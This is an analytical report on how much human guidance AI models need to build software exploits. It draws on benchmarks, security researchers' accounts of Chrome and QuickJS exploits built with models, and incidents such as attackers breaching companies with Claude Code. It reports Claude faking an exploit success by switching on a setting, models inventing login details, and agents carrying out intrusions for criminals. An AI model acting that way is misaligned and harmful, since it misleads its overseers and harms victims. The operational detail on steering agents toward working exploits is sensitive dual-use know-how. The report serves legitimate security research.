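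Guidance looked more helpful when the researchers tested both models in four harnesses, again counting the best of three attempts. The guiding questions raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and harness and lowered it in none. The largest gains came in a harness that let the agent keep a terminal session open, where GPT-4o solved 8 puzzles instead of 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 instead of 8. Claude's guided successes included a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. Without the questions, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

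The step limits complicate all these comparisons. An agent given five questions had up to 25 steps in total, compared with 15 in the unguided mode, but could use only five of them on the last question. Guided agents may therefore have had more time to understand the puzzle but less time to complete the attack. This could be one reason why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better with the questions in the basic harness.

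Knowing the intermediate facts was often not enough to solve a puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview answered nearly 47% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but it solved only 10% of the puzzles in either mode. On the hardest puzzle, the questions pointed to the necessary technique, but no model could carry it out.

With guidance, GPT-4o tripled its successes on AutoPenBench but solved only two more puzzles in a single attempt on Cybench. One explanation is that AutoPenBench used a person, who can respond to what the agent has just done, while Cybench used prepared questions, which can't correct a mistake their writer didn't foresee. Gioacchini and colleagues distinguish their method from Cybench's in this way. The tasks also differed. Advice can quickly solve the problem of choosing and configuring a ready-made exploit, but many of Cybench's competition puzzles required an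 idea or a calculation that the model couldn't manage.

Even the unguided tests contained some guidance. For example, agents knew they had succeeded when they found the secret text. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, in which agents solved 9 of 10 challenges, notes that a strict success criterion keeps agents working when they might otherwise settle for partial progress. Irregular therefore added a scenario in which the agents had to choose their own targets within a wide domain, but kept the secret texts so that it could score the results objectively. TrustedSec notes that published tests often put hints in the prompt, so an unguided model in one study may have received information that only the guided model gets in another.

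### Has the need for guidance fallen?

Forescout, a company that sells network security products, tested models in early 2025 with a person helping them, then repeated the tests in 2026 with agents working alone. Both rounds used the same two exploit tasks from a public hacking game. The models received the vulnerable code but no CVE description. The easier task was to overflow a buffer, and the harder one was to misuse a text-formatting function to change the program's memory.

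In 2025, the models could not run anything, so a researcher ran their code and told them what happened. The researcher also interpreted errors and steered the models away from methods that could not work on the target. Sometimes the researcher corrected the code without telling the model, to avoid "distracting" it. The corrections included fixing quotation marks and widening a range of memory addresses that a model had set too narrow. Recognising that a method of exploitation cannot work takes expertise beyond the ordinary programming knowledge needed to fix quotation marks.

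Gemini 2.5 Pro's first attempt at the harder task failed after more than two hours of dialogue, but its third succeeded with minor corrections. DeepSeek V3 needed much less help on the easier task, where its first exploit worked once the researcher filled in some values.

For the 2026 round, Forescout gave the models a terminal, analysis tools and simple prompts modelled on those of an inexperienced attacker. In both years, each model could try the easier task up to five times, and only those that solved it were supposed to continue to the harder one. Four of the eight models in the 2026 round solved the easier task without further help, and two of these, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also solved the harder one.

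Forescout's headline contrasts a 93% failure rate on exploit development in 2025 with half of the models producing working exploits in 2026. The comparison is misleading because the 2025 figure is for the harder task and the 2026 figure is for the easier one. The models also differed. In 2025, Forescout collected over 50 models, including obscure ones from criminal forums, and its tables give results for 44. In 2026, it selected successors to the previous year's best models and others that had done well on outside benchmarks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the second round also covered 50 models, but Forescout's results list eight.

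| Task | 2025, all 44 models, with a person's help | 2025, 17 commercial models, with a person's help | 2026, 8 models working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 15 (34%) | 9 (53%) | 4 (50%) |
| Harder | 3 (7%) | 3 (18%) | 2 (25%) |

The 93% also includes many models that never attempted the harder task because they had failed the easier one. Of the 15 models that solved the easier task, three (20%) also solved the harder one. The commercial models of 2025 make a fairer comparison with the selected models of 2026. Their success rates were similar, and the main change is that the newer models worked without anyone running their code or correcting their mistakes.

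That is progress, but the results for individual companies are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved the harder task with help in 2025, but none of their successors solved it alone in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro solved only the easier task, DeepSeek v3.2 solved neither, and GPT-5.3-Codex refused both. Forescout's table makes DeepSeek's result look less surprising because it leaves out V3 and compares v3.2 with a small local model from 2025 that had also failed.

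Forescout suggests that Gemini 3 Pro might have done better with some human guidance. In some runs, the model made a small error in a command, turned to fixing it and abandoned its plan for the exploit. In 2025, the researcher had fixed errors of this kind. The lack of help could also explain DeepSeek's decline, though with so few models and attempts, the decline could also be due to chance. Forescout did not test any of the 2026 models with human help on these tasks, so nobody knows how many more would have succeeded with it.

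Terminal access replaced part of the researcher's role. An agent that can run its own code doesn't need a person to copy commands and report the results, whatever its skill at exploitation. In 2025, the researcher also corrected and steered the model. The two successes on the harder task in 2026 are better evidence that some models had learned to work without that help. The evidence for the other six models is weaker, except for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose result is not evidence about its ability either way.

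Forescout sells an AI product for defenders, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI makes attacks easier. But it published enough detail for readers to check its main finding, and its table includes failures that a purely promotional report might have left out. Its claim that the best models are now accessible to inexperienced attackers goes beyond what it tested. The prompts imitated a beginner, but security researchers set up the agents, chose the tasks and judged the results. The old hacking game may also have been in the models' training data.

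### What these comparisons leave unmeasured

None of these experiments measured uplift, because none reported how people did on the same tasks without a model. AutoPenBench, Cybench and Forescout also did not isolate the ability to write an exploit from a description alone, because their models could use a ready-made exploit, solve a competition puzzle or read the vulnerable code.

A controlled trial of uplift would randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give them all the same newly published descriptions and time limit, and then run their exploits. A third group, in which the model works alone, would show what the people added. Novices and experts would need separate comparisons. In 2025, Forescout found that failing models sometimes produced correct fragments in different attempts. An expert could have assembled these into an exploit, but a novice would not have known which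 parts to trust.

A trial with too few participants can also miss a large effect. If 20% of people could exploit a given flaw alone and 40% could do so with a model, a trial in which each person attempted one flaw would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a dozen people per group, the trial could easily miss it. Having each person attempt several flaws would reduce the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because one person's results tend to resemble each other.

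The trial would also have to record what the people did. If an expert with a model succeeds more often than the model alone, the reason may be a correct diagnosis of the flaw, a well-timed restart or three more hours of work. Equal limits on time and attempts would rule out some of these explanations, and a log of messages would help separate technical guidance, such as the diagnosis, from operational guidance, such as the restart. Without the limits and the log, the trial would show that the expert helped but not which part of that help an automated harness could replace.

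## Security researchers' accounts of building exploits with a model

Experiments that vary human guidance usually measure whether it helped, but record little about what the helper did or why. Some security researchers who have spent days building an exploit with a model describe in detail what help they gave and why. Each account covers a single case with no comparison, so it can't show how much the help raised the chance of success.

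### A week with Claude Opus

Mohan Pedhapati co-founded Hacktron, which sells automated code review. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (April 2026), he describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Chrome inside Discord, a chat application. Many desktop applications contain their own copy of Chrome and update it late. Discord's was nine major versions behind, so it still had many flaws that Google had already fixed and made public.

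Pedhapati first had Claude collect the CVEs patched since Discord's version and read the history of changes to V8, looking for bugs that seemed easy to exploit. Most of the money went on this search. Over 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed before finding a combination that worked.

The finished exploit used two bugs. The first had no public exploit, and Claude took about a day to build a primitive from the record of the patch. The second was a V8 sandbox bypass that another researcher had already reported. Pedhapati picked it from Chrome's public bug tracker and told Claude to combine it with the first. After four days, the exploit could open the calculator program, a traditional, harmless demonstration of ACE. It ran on a test copy of the same major version of Chrome. An attack on Discord's users would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the code.

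The project took a week, $2,283 in fees for using the models and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, which he spent getting Claude out of dead ends. He values that time at $4,000 and argues that an exploit is already profitable at a total cost of $6,283, citing Google's $10,000 reward and the $5,000 that Discord paid Hacktron for its last report. But Google's reward covers only the latest version, and $5,000 is less than the total cost. The profit would have had to come from less legitimate buyers, some of whom had offered him ten times what Discord paid.

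### Sorting the help

Pedhapati calls his role "purely operational". He noticed when Claude was repeating itself without making progress, ended hopeless sessions and steered it toward better targets. He writes that he never used the debugger and never explained V8 or any exploitation method to Claude.

Later in the same post, he lists Claude's weaknesses and describes giving it more help than that. When Claude got stuck on something he did not understand either, he had to learn that part of the problem, find where Claude had gone wrong and guide it forward. He found this one of the most time-consuming parts. Claude rarely recovered on its own, and he had to step in with "very specific direction".

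| What Pedhapati did | Kind of help |
|---|---|
| Ended sessions that were going nowhere | Operational |
| Saved progress and carried it over to new sessions | Operational |
| Told Claude to read the code and test its guesses | Operational for the most part, since this is good advice for any programming task |
| Rejected a false success | Operational, but he had to know what a real exploit would look like |
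| Chose Discord as the target | Technical |
| Chose the first bug after Claude had passed over it | Technical |
| Chose the published way past the sandbox | Technical |
| Worked out a problem himself and told Claude how to proceed | Technical |

Choosing Discord made the task much easier. Chrome normally has a second sandbox around each web page, separate from the one inside V8, but Discord had switched it off for its main window. An exploit for Discord therefore needed two bugs, while most of the other applications Pedhapati considered would have needed three. He thinks Claude could probably have managed a third bug with more help, but he ran out of patience.

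A different Hacktron researcher made a similar choice in an attack on PostHog, a company whose software Hacktron uses. An automated scan had found that PostHog ran a browser without its sandbox. According to Hacktron, most security teams would only have reported this. The researcher saw that it could lead to something more serious, and after about 36 hours of work with Claude, he could run code on PostHog's live system.

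The choice of the first Chrome bug shows how much guidance a short message can contain. Claude had examined the bug, and its notes convinced Pedhapati that it was workable, but Claude did not recognise it as the easier one. Pedhapati told Claude to work on it, which ended the most expensive part of the project. He had a better sense than Claude of which bugs were difficult. Claude failed on another bug that he already knew how to exploit, and neither of them could exploit a third.

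In the false success, Claude had switched on an application setting that lets web pages start other programs, then used it to open the calculator without exploiting anything. A novice who saw the calculator appear might have accepted this as a working exploit.

A better harness could have done some of this work. Kang and colleagues' harness automatically gave a stuck model a fresh start, and a grader like Lee and Brumley's would have rejected the false success. Choosing the bug would be harder to automate, because it depended on predicting which of many unfinished attempts would succeed.

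Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than the one Pedhapati used, never reached ACE in Lee and Brumley's benchmark. Pedhapati's guidance may explain his success, but so may his larger budget and his choice of bug. He spent about 50 times what an average run of Opus 4.7 with nudges cost, and he and Claude could look through years of fixes for one that suited them, whereas the benchmark assigned each bug in advance.

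### A newer model, with fewer nudges

About three months later, Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reported a similar test on a recent version of Chrome. He used Grok 4.5 and two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Medium and Ultra. Ultra built a complete exploit in three days for $1,597, with what he calls "limited nudges".

Most of the weaknesses he had listed in April did not appear in this run. Ultra tested its assumptions and usually abandoned an idea when the evidence contradicted it. It delegated about 70% of the work to 74 sub-agents, which were copies of itself with their own tasks. The main agent had to shorten its history 33 times, discarding an average of over 90% each time, but it could recover the details from files it had saved.

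This is fairly good evidence that the newer model needed less help. Pedhapati does not report how many nudges he sent, what they contained or how many hours he spent, so it is unclear how much less. The task had also changed, because he told the models in advance which intermediate abilities to build, following the tiers in Lee and Brumley's benchmark, so they began with a plan for the exploit.

He stopped Grok and Medium because they were making no progress. By then, each had used between 430 and 460 million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, compared with 2.1 billion for Ultra. Medium kept retrying approaches that had already failed, so he may well have been right to stop it. But because he chose when to stop them, nobody knows what either would have done with as many tokens as Ultra.

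### Expertise supplied before the run

An expert can also do most of the work before the model starts. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes experiments from January in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote exploits without human help during the runs. The target was QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages.

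The flaw was a zero-day that another of Sean Heelan's agents had found, so there was no published exploit to copy. According to *Anamnesis*, the collection of code and data from the experiments, the agents received more than a description, since they had a bug report and a proof of concept that triggered the flaw.

Heelan set up six scenarios with different defences and different goals, such as starting another program or writing a file. The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. The agents solved most scenarios in under an hour. Each agent had ten runs, so the counts of solved scenarios are closer to best-of-ten scores than to single-run success rates. Each run could use up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

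The hardest scenario combined several modern defences with a version of QuickJS from which Heelan had removed every function for using files. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours. The successful run cost $50, but Heelan puts the true cost at about $150 because he was running four agents at once.

He supplied a flaw worth exploiting, an input that triggered it, a place to run code, suitable tools and a clear goal. He also supplied a program that checked after each attempt whether QuickJS had done something it normally can't do, such as opening a network connection. This check could reject a false success, as Pedhapati had done with Claude's, without a person watching the run.

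Besides preparation, the difficulty of the tasks helps explain why Heelan's agents could work alone and Pedhapati's could not. Heelan notes that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. His agents also worked on one flaw with a known trigger, while Pedhapati's Claude agents had to search through years of fixes and then combine two bugs.

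Heelan concludes that exploit development will soon depend more on how many tokens an organisation can buy than on how many experts it employs. He argues this can happen wherever an agent can search for a solution and check it without human help. Both conditions hold when an attacker has a private copy of the target. He is less confident about work inside a guarded network, where one wrong action can expose the attacker and end the search. His concern fits OWASP's finding that autonomous agents were noisy.

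Accounts of autonomous work often leave out the human preparation. The security company XBOW claimed that its tool found flaws with "no human input", but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that people had curated the rules on what the tool could attack and built a scoring system to select the most valuable targets. *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (July 2026), by Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber, put the cost of finding a way to take over WordPress sites with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at $25. Kues adapted a prompt that OpenAI had used before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. The $25 covers the model's work but not his, though adapting the prompt may have taken little effort.

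### Adapting an exploit that already works

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* compares five models on the same task. "php2shell" refers to two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a majority of websites. Each model received an exploit that worked on one PHP server and had to adapt it to another. The new server ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and a separate program relayed web traffic to it. To succeed, the model had to retrieve a secret file.

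| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Retrieved the file | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrieved the file | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Succeeded only on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Never completed the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Never completed the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |

The exploit already included everything that a model starting from a description would have to work out, from triggering the flaw to controlling the program. The models still had to adapt it to a server they couldn't look inside. The exploit depended on the exact PHP version and its memory layout, and several consecutive requests had to reach the same copy of the program. The models had to infer such details from the server's replies.

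Writing an exploit from a description can be easier than adapting one in one respect, because the writer can use a private copy of the software and inspect it after every failure. A model's success or failure at adapting an exploit therefore doesn't show whether it could have written it. GLM 5.3 succeeded when it could examine the software and failed when it couldn't. This is compatible with Anyday Security's claim that the same model helped to take over a Linux machine, since a kernel exploit of that kind runs on the machine it attacks.

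Hacktron gives one result per model, so luck may have affected individual results. Luck is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, since even if each open model had a 50% chance of success, all three would fail only one time in eight. Lower spending doesn't explain the failures well either, as Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about as much as the two successful models and made no progress. Hacktron suggests that this gap is one reason the attacks after the PHP disclosure were less widespread than many people had expected, but five runs against one server are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

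In a second, uncontrolled case, Hacktron had Mythos adapt the company's existing exploits to an unusual server that a stranger had set up as a public challenge. Mythos got an exploit working on a near-identical local copy in under two hours. The real server was harder because other contestants' attacks kept crashing it. After almost four hours, the researcher told Mythos to attack during the lulls, and it wrote a program that waited for the server to recover and then attacked immediately. This advice was technical guidance because it described how the target was behaving, although it contained nothing about the flaw. Almost two hours later, Mythos had still not completed the attack, and someone else won the challenge.

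### A reporter who could not code

The researchers in these cases had years of experience, but Greg Otto, a reporter at CyberScoop, had never looked for a software flaw and describes himself as better with words than code. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) recounts finding a flaw in six hours with two free models. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin (an add-on that gives a website extra features) with more than 40,000 active installations. His case is about finding a flaw, so it is only indirect evidence about writing exploits from published descriptions.

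Otto mostly followed the model's guidance, whereas the person in the Chrome case guided the model. He wanted software that mattered but that thousands of researchers had not already examined. Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested file-management plugins, and he chose WPIDE. He installed it, opened its files and searched for a term the model had given him, without knowing what it meant. He writes that he treated unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map".

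Otto supplied the idea, a computer, several hours of patience and the decision to report what he found. As a cybersecurity reporter, he also knew that criminals had exploited similar file-handling software, so he could tell that Gemini's suggestion was sensible. Someone from outside the field might not have thought to try, or known where to send the report.

Otto wrote his technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), with help from another model, GLM-5.3-Flash. It shows that the maker's fix for an earlier flaw in the plugin, which a CVE record had described in July, was incomplete and left the flaw that Otto found. The report also describes a test on a copy of the plugin, in which an attack ran code on the server. A real attacker would have needed a logged-in administrator to open a malicious page. The maker released corrected versions nine days after Otto reported the flaw.

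He almost certainly could not have done this in six hours without a model, so the case is evidence that a model can make a novice more capable, though nobody measured the effect. But WordPress plugins are unusually easy targets. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026) describes an automated system that found more than 300 critical flaws in them in 72 hours, for about $20 each. Steven Yu, one of the researchers who ran it, warned that this price depends heavily on code quality, which varies widely among plugins because volunteers maintain many of them. A novice following a model's directions would probably make much less progress against V8.

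People still had to spend time checking the results. Yu's team needed 30 to 60 minutes to verify each flaw by hand, which Yu called the main bottleneck. Otto had only one flaw to check and could leave the final judgement to Patchstack, the organisation that received his report.

### Who writes these accounts

Pedhapati was an expert who knew his target long before he gave it to Claude. In 2022, he had presented research on attacking desktop applications that contain their own copy of Chrome, and he had previously found a way to run code through Discord. A beginner might have needed far longer than the 20 hours he spent guiding Claude or, more likely, would not have known which sessions to stop.

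Hacktron argues that the well-known results with frontier models came "with a skilled operator in the loop", meaning someone who knows what to look for, sets the goal and interrupts at the right moment. In the same post, Hacktron advertises its own product as needing no operator, so it has a reason to emphasise how much supervision other people's tools require. It also has a partnership with OpenAI, whose model did best in Pedhapati's second Chrome test. The partnership is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat his tests, although his accounts also include unflattering details, such as the 27 failed approaches.

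Failures are less likely to be published, because a researcher who spends two weeks working with a model and ends up with no exploit has little to report. Vectra AI's *You are the Blackboard* is an exception. In it, a researcher describes spending a couple of weeks coordinating several agents, passing information between them and choosing among their ideas. His guidance resembled Pedhapati's in many ways. He was looking for a way to run code on a system without logging in. He did not find one, but the agents found some lesser problems that nobody had identified before. We can't estimate from the published successes how often an expert and a model succeed together, because we don't know how many other researchers failed and published nothing.

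## What real attacks show about human involvement

Attackers rarely publish their methods, so investigators have to infer from the evidence what a model did and what a person did. Occasionally they recover every message the attacker sent to the model. More often they have only a server, a piece of code or the damage, and can learn much less about the person's role.

### Vague instructions and fourteen break-ins

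The fullest record comes from OALABS, a group of malware researchers. An attacker broke into a server owned by a friend of the group and used it to attack other targets. The friend copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the server. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, including the attacker's messages and the models' reasoning. The folder also contained evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

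In Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the researchers say the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, checked that it had gained access and collected the data. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, the attacker pasted in a list of addresses and wrote "recon this" ("recon" is short for reconnaissance).

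In that message, the attacker told Claude where to look but nothing about the flaws or how to exploit them, so the guidance was operational. He also chose the victims and decided to steal from them, and later had Claude rank them by how much ransom they might pay. None of these decisions required knowing how an exploit works.

OALABS inferred from the messages that the attacker lacked technical skill. An expert who trusted the agent might also write short, vague instructions, but probably would not have asked it to edit a CV containing his real name, as this attacker did. He did have some experience of crime, though. His folder contained several stolen copies of other people's Claude installations, which suggests that he took them routinely.

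This case is better evidence than Forescout's tests that inexperienced attackers can use such models, because one did. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least one generation behind the frontier. However, the 14 break-ins may not all have required difficult exploits, since a company with an old flaw or a weak password is much easier to breach than an up-to-date browser.

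The logs contain no sign that the attacker made any money. One machine he broke into had a wallet with almost 70 bitcoin, worth about $4 million, but he couldn't spend them because the file with the keys was encrypted.

### An estimate of the human share

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign it calls GTG-1002. It had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September and concluded, with high confidence, that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

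Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. People chose the targets and built the framework in which Claude looked for flaws and wrote exploit code. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers could not rely on its reports without checking them.

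Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the estimate, partly because the company had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that investigators usually share so that others can check their findings. Outsiders also could not see the attackers' conversations with Claude and had to rely on Anthropic's description of them.

The percentage is also hard to interpret because it depends on what is counted. Suppose a person takes five of the 1,000 actions in a campaign. The model has done 99.5% of the work by number of actions, but if one of the person's five was to reject a set of invented passwords, the campaign might have failed without it. The number of decision points is therefore more informative than the percentage. A description of what each decision required would make it more useful still, because approving the next stage of an attack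 takes much less expertise than working out why an exploit has failed.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, said in its March 2026 annual report that it did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*). This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, since a few AI-driven campaigns could take place in a year when most breaches happened in other ways.

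### From patch to attack without an operator

The 16 November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attacks with even less human involvement, as attackers move from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* gives details of one example, a framework called exploit_agent that Google's investigators found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet.

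The framework uses several models, some from AI companies and some running locally. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop".

The claim is plausible because laboratory tests had already shown that agents can turn patches into exploits. But exploit_agent starts from the patch diff rather than a vulnerability description alone, and it attacks web applications, which are often easier to exploit than browsers or kernels.

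The server also contained data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not explicitly establish that exploit_agent's exploits obtained this data, and does not give the number of victims. The server had scripts for guessing passwords too, so the operator could have stolen some or all of the data without a new exploit.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a stronger claim in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, an article in the Australian technology publication Information Age. She said the case was the first Google has identified in which an attacker used models to automate the whole sequence, from discovering a flaw to exploiting it for unauthorised access to organisations. Her account suggests that at least one exploit worked, but it doesn't show how many failed. The operator may still have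 been testing the system, since a comment in Russian in a configuration file labels it a "pilot".

Someone still had to connect the models, pay for or steal access to them, and decide what to attack. Google inferred from data about the victims that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, another Russian comment is an instruction to enter the framework's access keys "here, not in the chat". This sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user, so a model may have helped build the framework too. "Without a human in the loop" therefore describes what happened after a person had set up the system, much as it would in Heelan's experiments.

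SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an earlier case with the same division of work. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up agents with written instructions for finding and collecting login details. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator and obtained thousands of credentials in under six hours, though their instructions may have contained a good deal of technical guidance.

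Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The attack frameworks Google has seen so far mainly exploit simple flaws. They also give up stealth for speed, as the autonomous agents in OWASP's comparison did.

### Recognising a model by its code

In Google's other case, investigators had much less evidence of how the attackers worked. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an exploit that criminals had planned to use against many targets. It used a zero-day flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web page. The flaw let an attacker with a valid username and password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

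Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence it gives comes mostly from the exploit script, which had detailed help menus, unusually tidy formatting and many explanatory notes like those in teaching materials. The script also included a severity score that Google believes a model made up. Google does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

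These signs are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. Google supports its conclusion by noting that the developers had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the code. Models are good at noticing this kind of mistake, which automated tools that look for crashes tend to miss, but a person reading the code could notice it too.

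The script also shows almost nothing about how much a person guided the model, because the same program could come from a single request or from a week of expert corrections. Anthropic (2026) wrote in September that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. Investigators could once infer an attacker's skill from the quality of the attack, but that quality may now come from a model.

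The criminals clearly made some decisions themselves, including forming a partnership and planning a mass attack. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, explains why a mass attack makes sense in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*. He says extortionists have to keep changing targets, which makes it hard to use a zero-day for long, so their best option is to use it quickly. Google helped the software's maker deal with the flaw and says this may have prevented the attack, so nobody can tell how well the exploit would have worked.

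The flaw was a zero-day with no published description, so the case is little evidence of whether a model can work from one. In a more relevant example from the same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google concludes that this gives the group a larger collection of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. Google does not report how many of the exploits worked or how much the group's own experts contributed.

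### The PHP patches and the PaperCut attacks

Published exploits can far outnumber working ones, as happened with the two PHP flaws described earlier. The official patches came out on 21 October 2026. By then, Hindustan Times reports, a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code were already public. Hundreds of non-working PoCs then appeared online, and security teams had to test them while watching for real attacks.

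Google attributes these PoCs to language models. That is probably right for most of them, given how quickly they appeared, but people may have written some. Some could also have worked on their authors' own machines, since Hacktron notes that even working PoCs rarely transfer easily to another server. In the other cases, the author may have posted a model's answer without running it, and so missed that it didn't work.

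Successful attacks were much rarer. Hacktron reported a lot of scanning and many exploitation attempts by 26 October. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded successful attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to observe attackers. But there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale exploitation, and neither flaw was in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

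Those were only the first five days after the patches. Accounts of Google's report of 16 November, nearly four weeks after the patches, describe the many false exploits and do not mention a mass compromise. Quiet break-ins could have gone unnoticed, but a campaign against a large share of the world's websites would be hard to hide for that long.

One of Hacktron's explanations is that attackers have little reason to bother, because stolen data is hard to sell and crime risks prison. But those deterrents apply to most attacks, and they did not protect users of PaperCut, an office printer management program. In late August, researchers used AI to build working exploits for two PaperCut flaws within a day of their disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, a security firm saw an attacker hitting hundreds of organisations. According to Hindustan Times, the attacker probably used AI to build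 the attack and choose the targets.

A better explanation for the difference seems to be that the PHP exploit is hard to adapt to each server. The open-weight models failed at this step in Hacktron's comparison. PaperCut, by contrast, is a single product that probably runs in much the same way at many organisations, so an attacker could reuse one exploit with few changes.

The speed of the PaperCut exploits alone doesn't show what AI added, because the first known attempt to exploit Heartbleed, in 2014, also came within a day of disclosure. The scale is more suggestive, because attacking hundreds of organisations involves a lot of repetitive work that an agent can do. But criminals carried out mass attacks long before they had language models, and the published accounts don't separate the attacker's work from the model's.

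### Why incidents give no success rate

Reports of attacks, like researchers' accounts of their own exploits, usually leave out the failures, and often don't give an exact number of successes either.

| Case | Known successes | Known attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OALABS | At least 14 companies | Not reported |
| GTG-1002 | A small number of organisations | About 30 organisations |
| exploit_agent | Stolen data from an undisclosed number of victims | Not reported |
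| Zero-day found in May | None known | None known |
| PHP flaws, by 26 October | Some, against honeypots | Many, but no total |

The attacker's success rate in the OALABS case would be 70% if he tried 20 companies, but less than 1% if he tried 2,000. The 1,000 sessions do not show how many he tried, because one session could cover many targets and some were about other things, such as his CV.

GTG-1002 comes closest to having a success rate, but the rate is per organisation rather than per exploit. The attackers could have tried dozens of exploits against each organisation, or got in with a stolen password and no exploit. State-sponsored spies may also choose better-defended targets than ordinary criminals, so their success rate may not apply to other attackers.

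Failed attempts are easy to miss. An exploit that does nothing may leave only an odd line in a server's records, which nobody reads. An attacker who gives up while practising on a private copy of the software leaves no trace on anyone else's system. Google also reports, according to Hindustan Times, that attackers have had trouble with models inventing details and even targets, and an attack on an invented target has no victim to report it.

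The surviving logs are also an unrepresentative sample. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, has collected many prompt logs from attackers, and credits this partly to the attackers' mistakes. The attacker in the OALABS case left his logs on a server he did not control. Careful attackers are less likely to do this, and they may be better at exploitation, so the logs probably overrepresent novices who depend heavily on the model. An AI company can also see careful attackers' conversations, but only those with its own models, and it cannot see conversations with an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine.

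Counting exploits across the whole internet does not solve the problem either. Google found that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If both grew at the same rate, the share of disclosed flaws with an exploit would not have changed, but AI could still have caused the rise, because it helps people find flaws as well as exploit them.

Honeypots could provide some of the missing information, because they record failed attacks as well as successful ones. For a flaw like those in PHP, defenders could calculate what share of the exploits sent to their honeypots worked. They would still have trouble telling which exploits came from a model, and they could not see whether a person had helped write them.

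## How human help changes a judgement of autonomous capability

Investigators can rarely tell how often an attacker failed or what a person contributed to the attack. Testers can record both, but they often publish a single success rate, either for the model working alone or for a person working with it. Neither rate measures how much the model improved what the person could do.

### The model alone, the person with the model, and uplift

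The *autonomous success rate* is the share of tasks a model completes without help after the start. The *assisted success rate* is the share a person completes with the model. Uplift is the assisted rate minus the rate for the same kind of person working without the model, so it depends on who that person is.

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Alone | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
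| Novice | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Expert | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Model | 30% | | |

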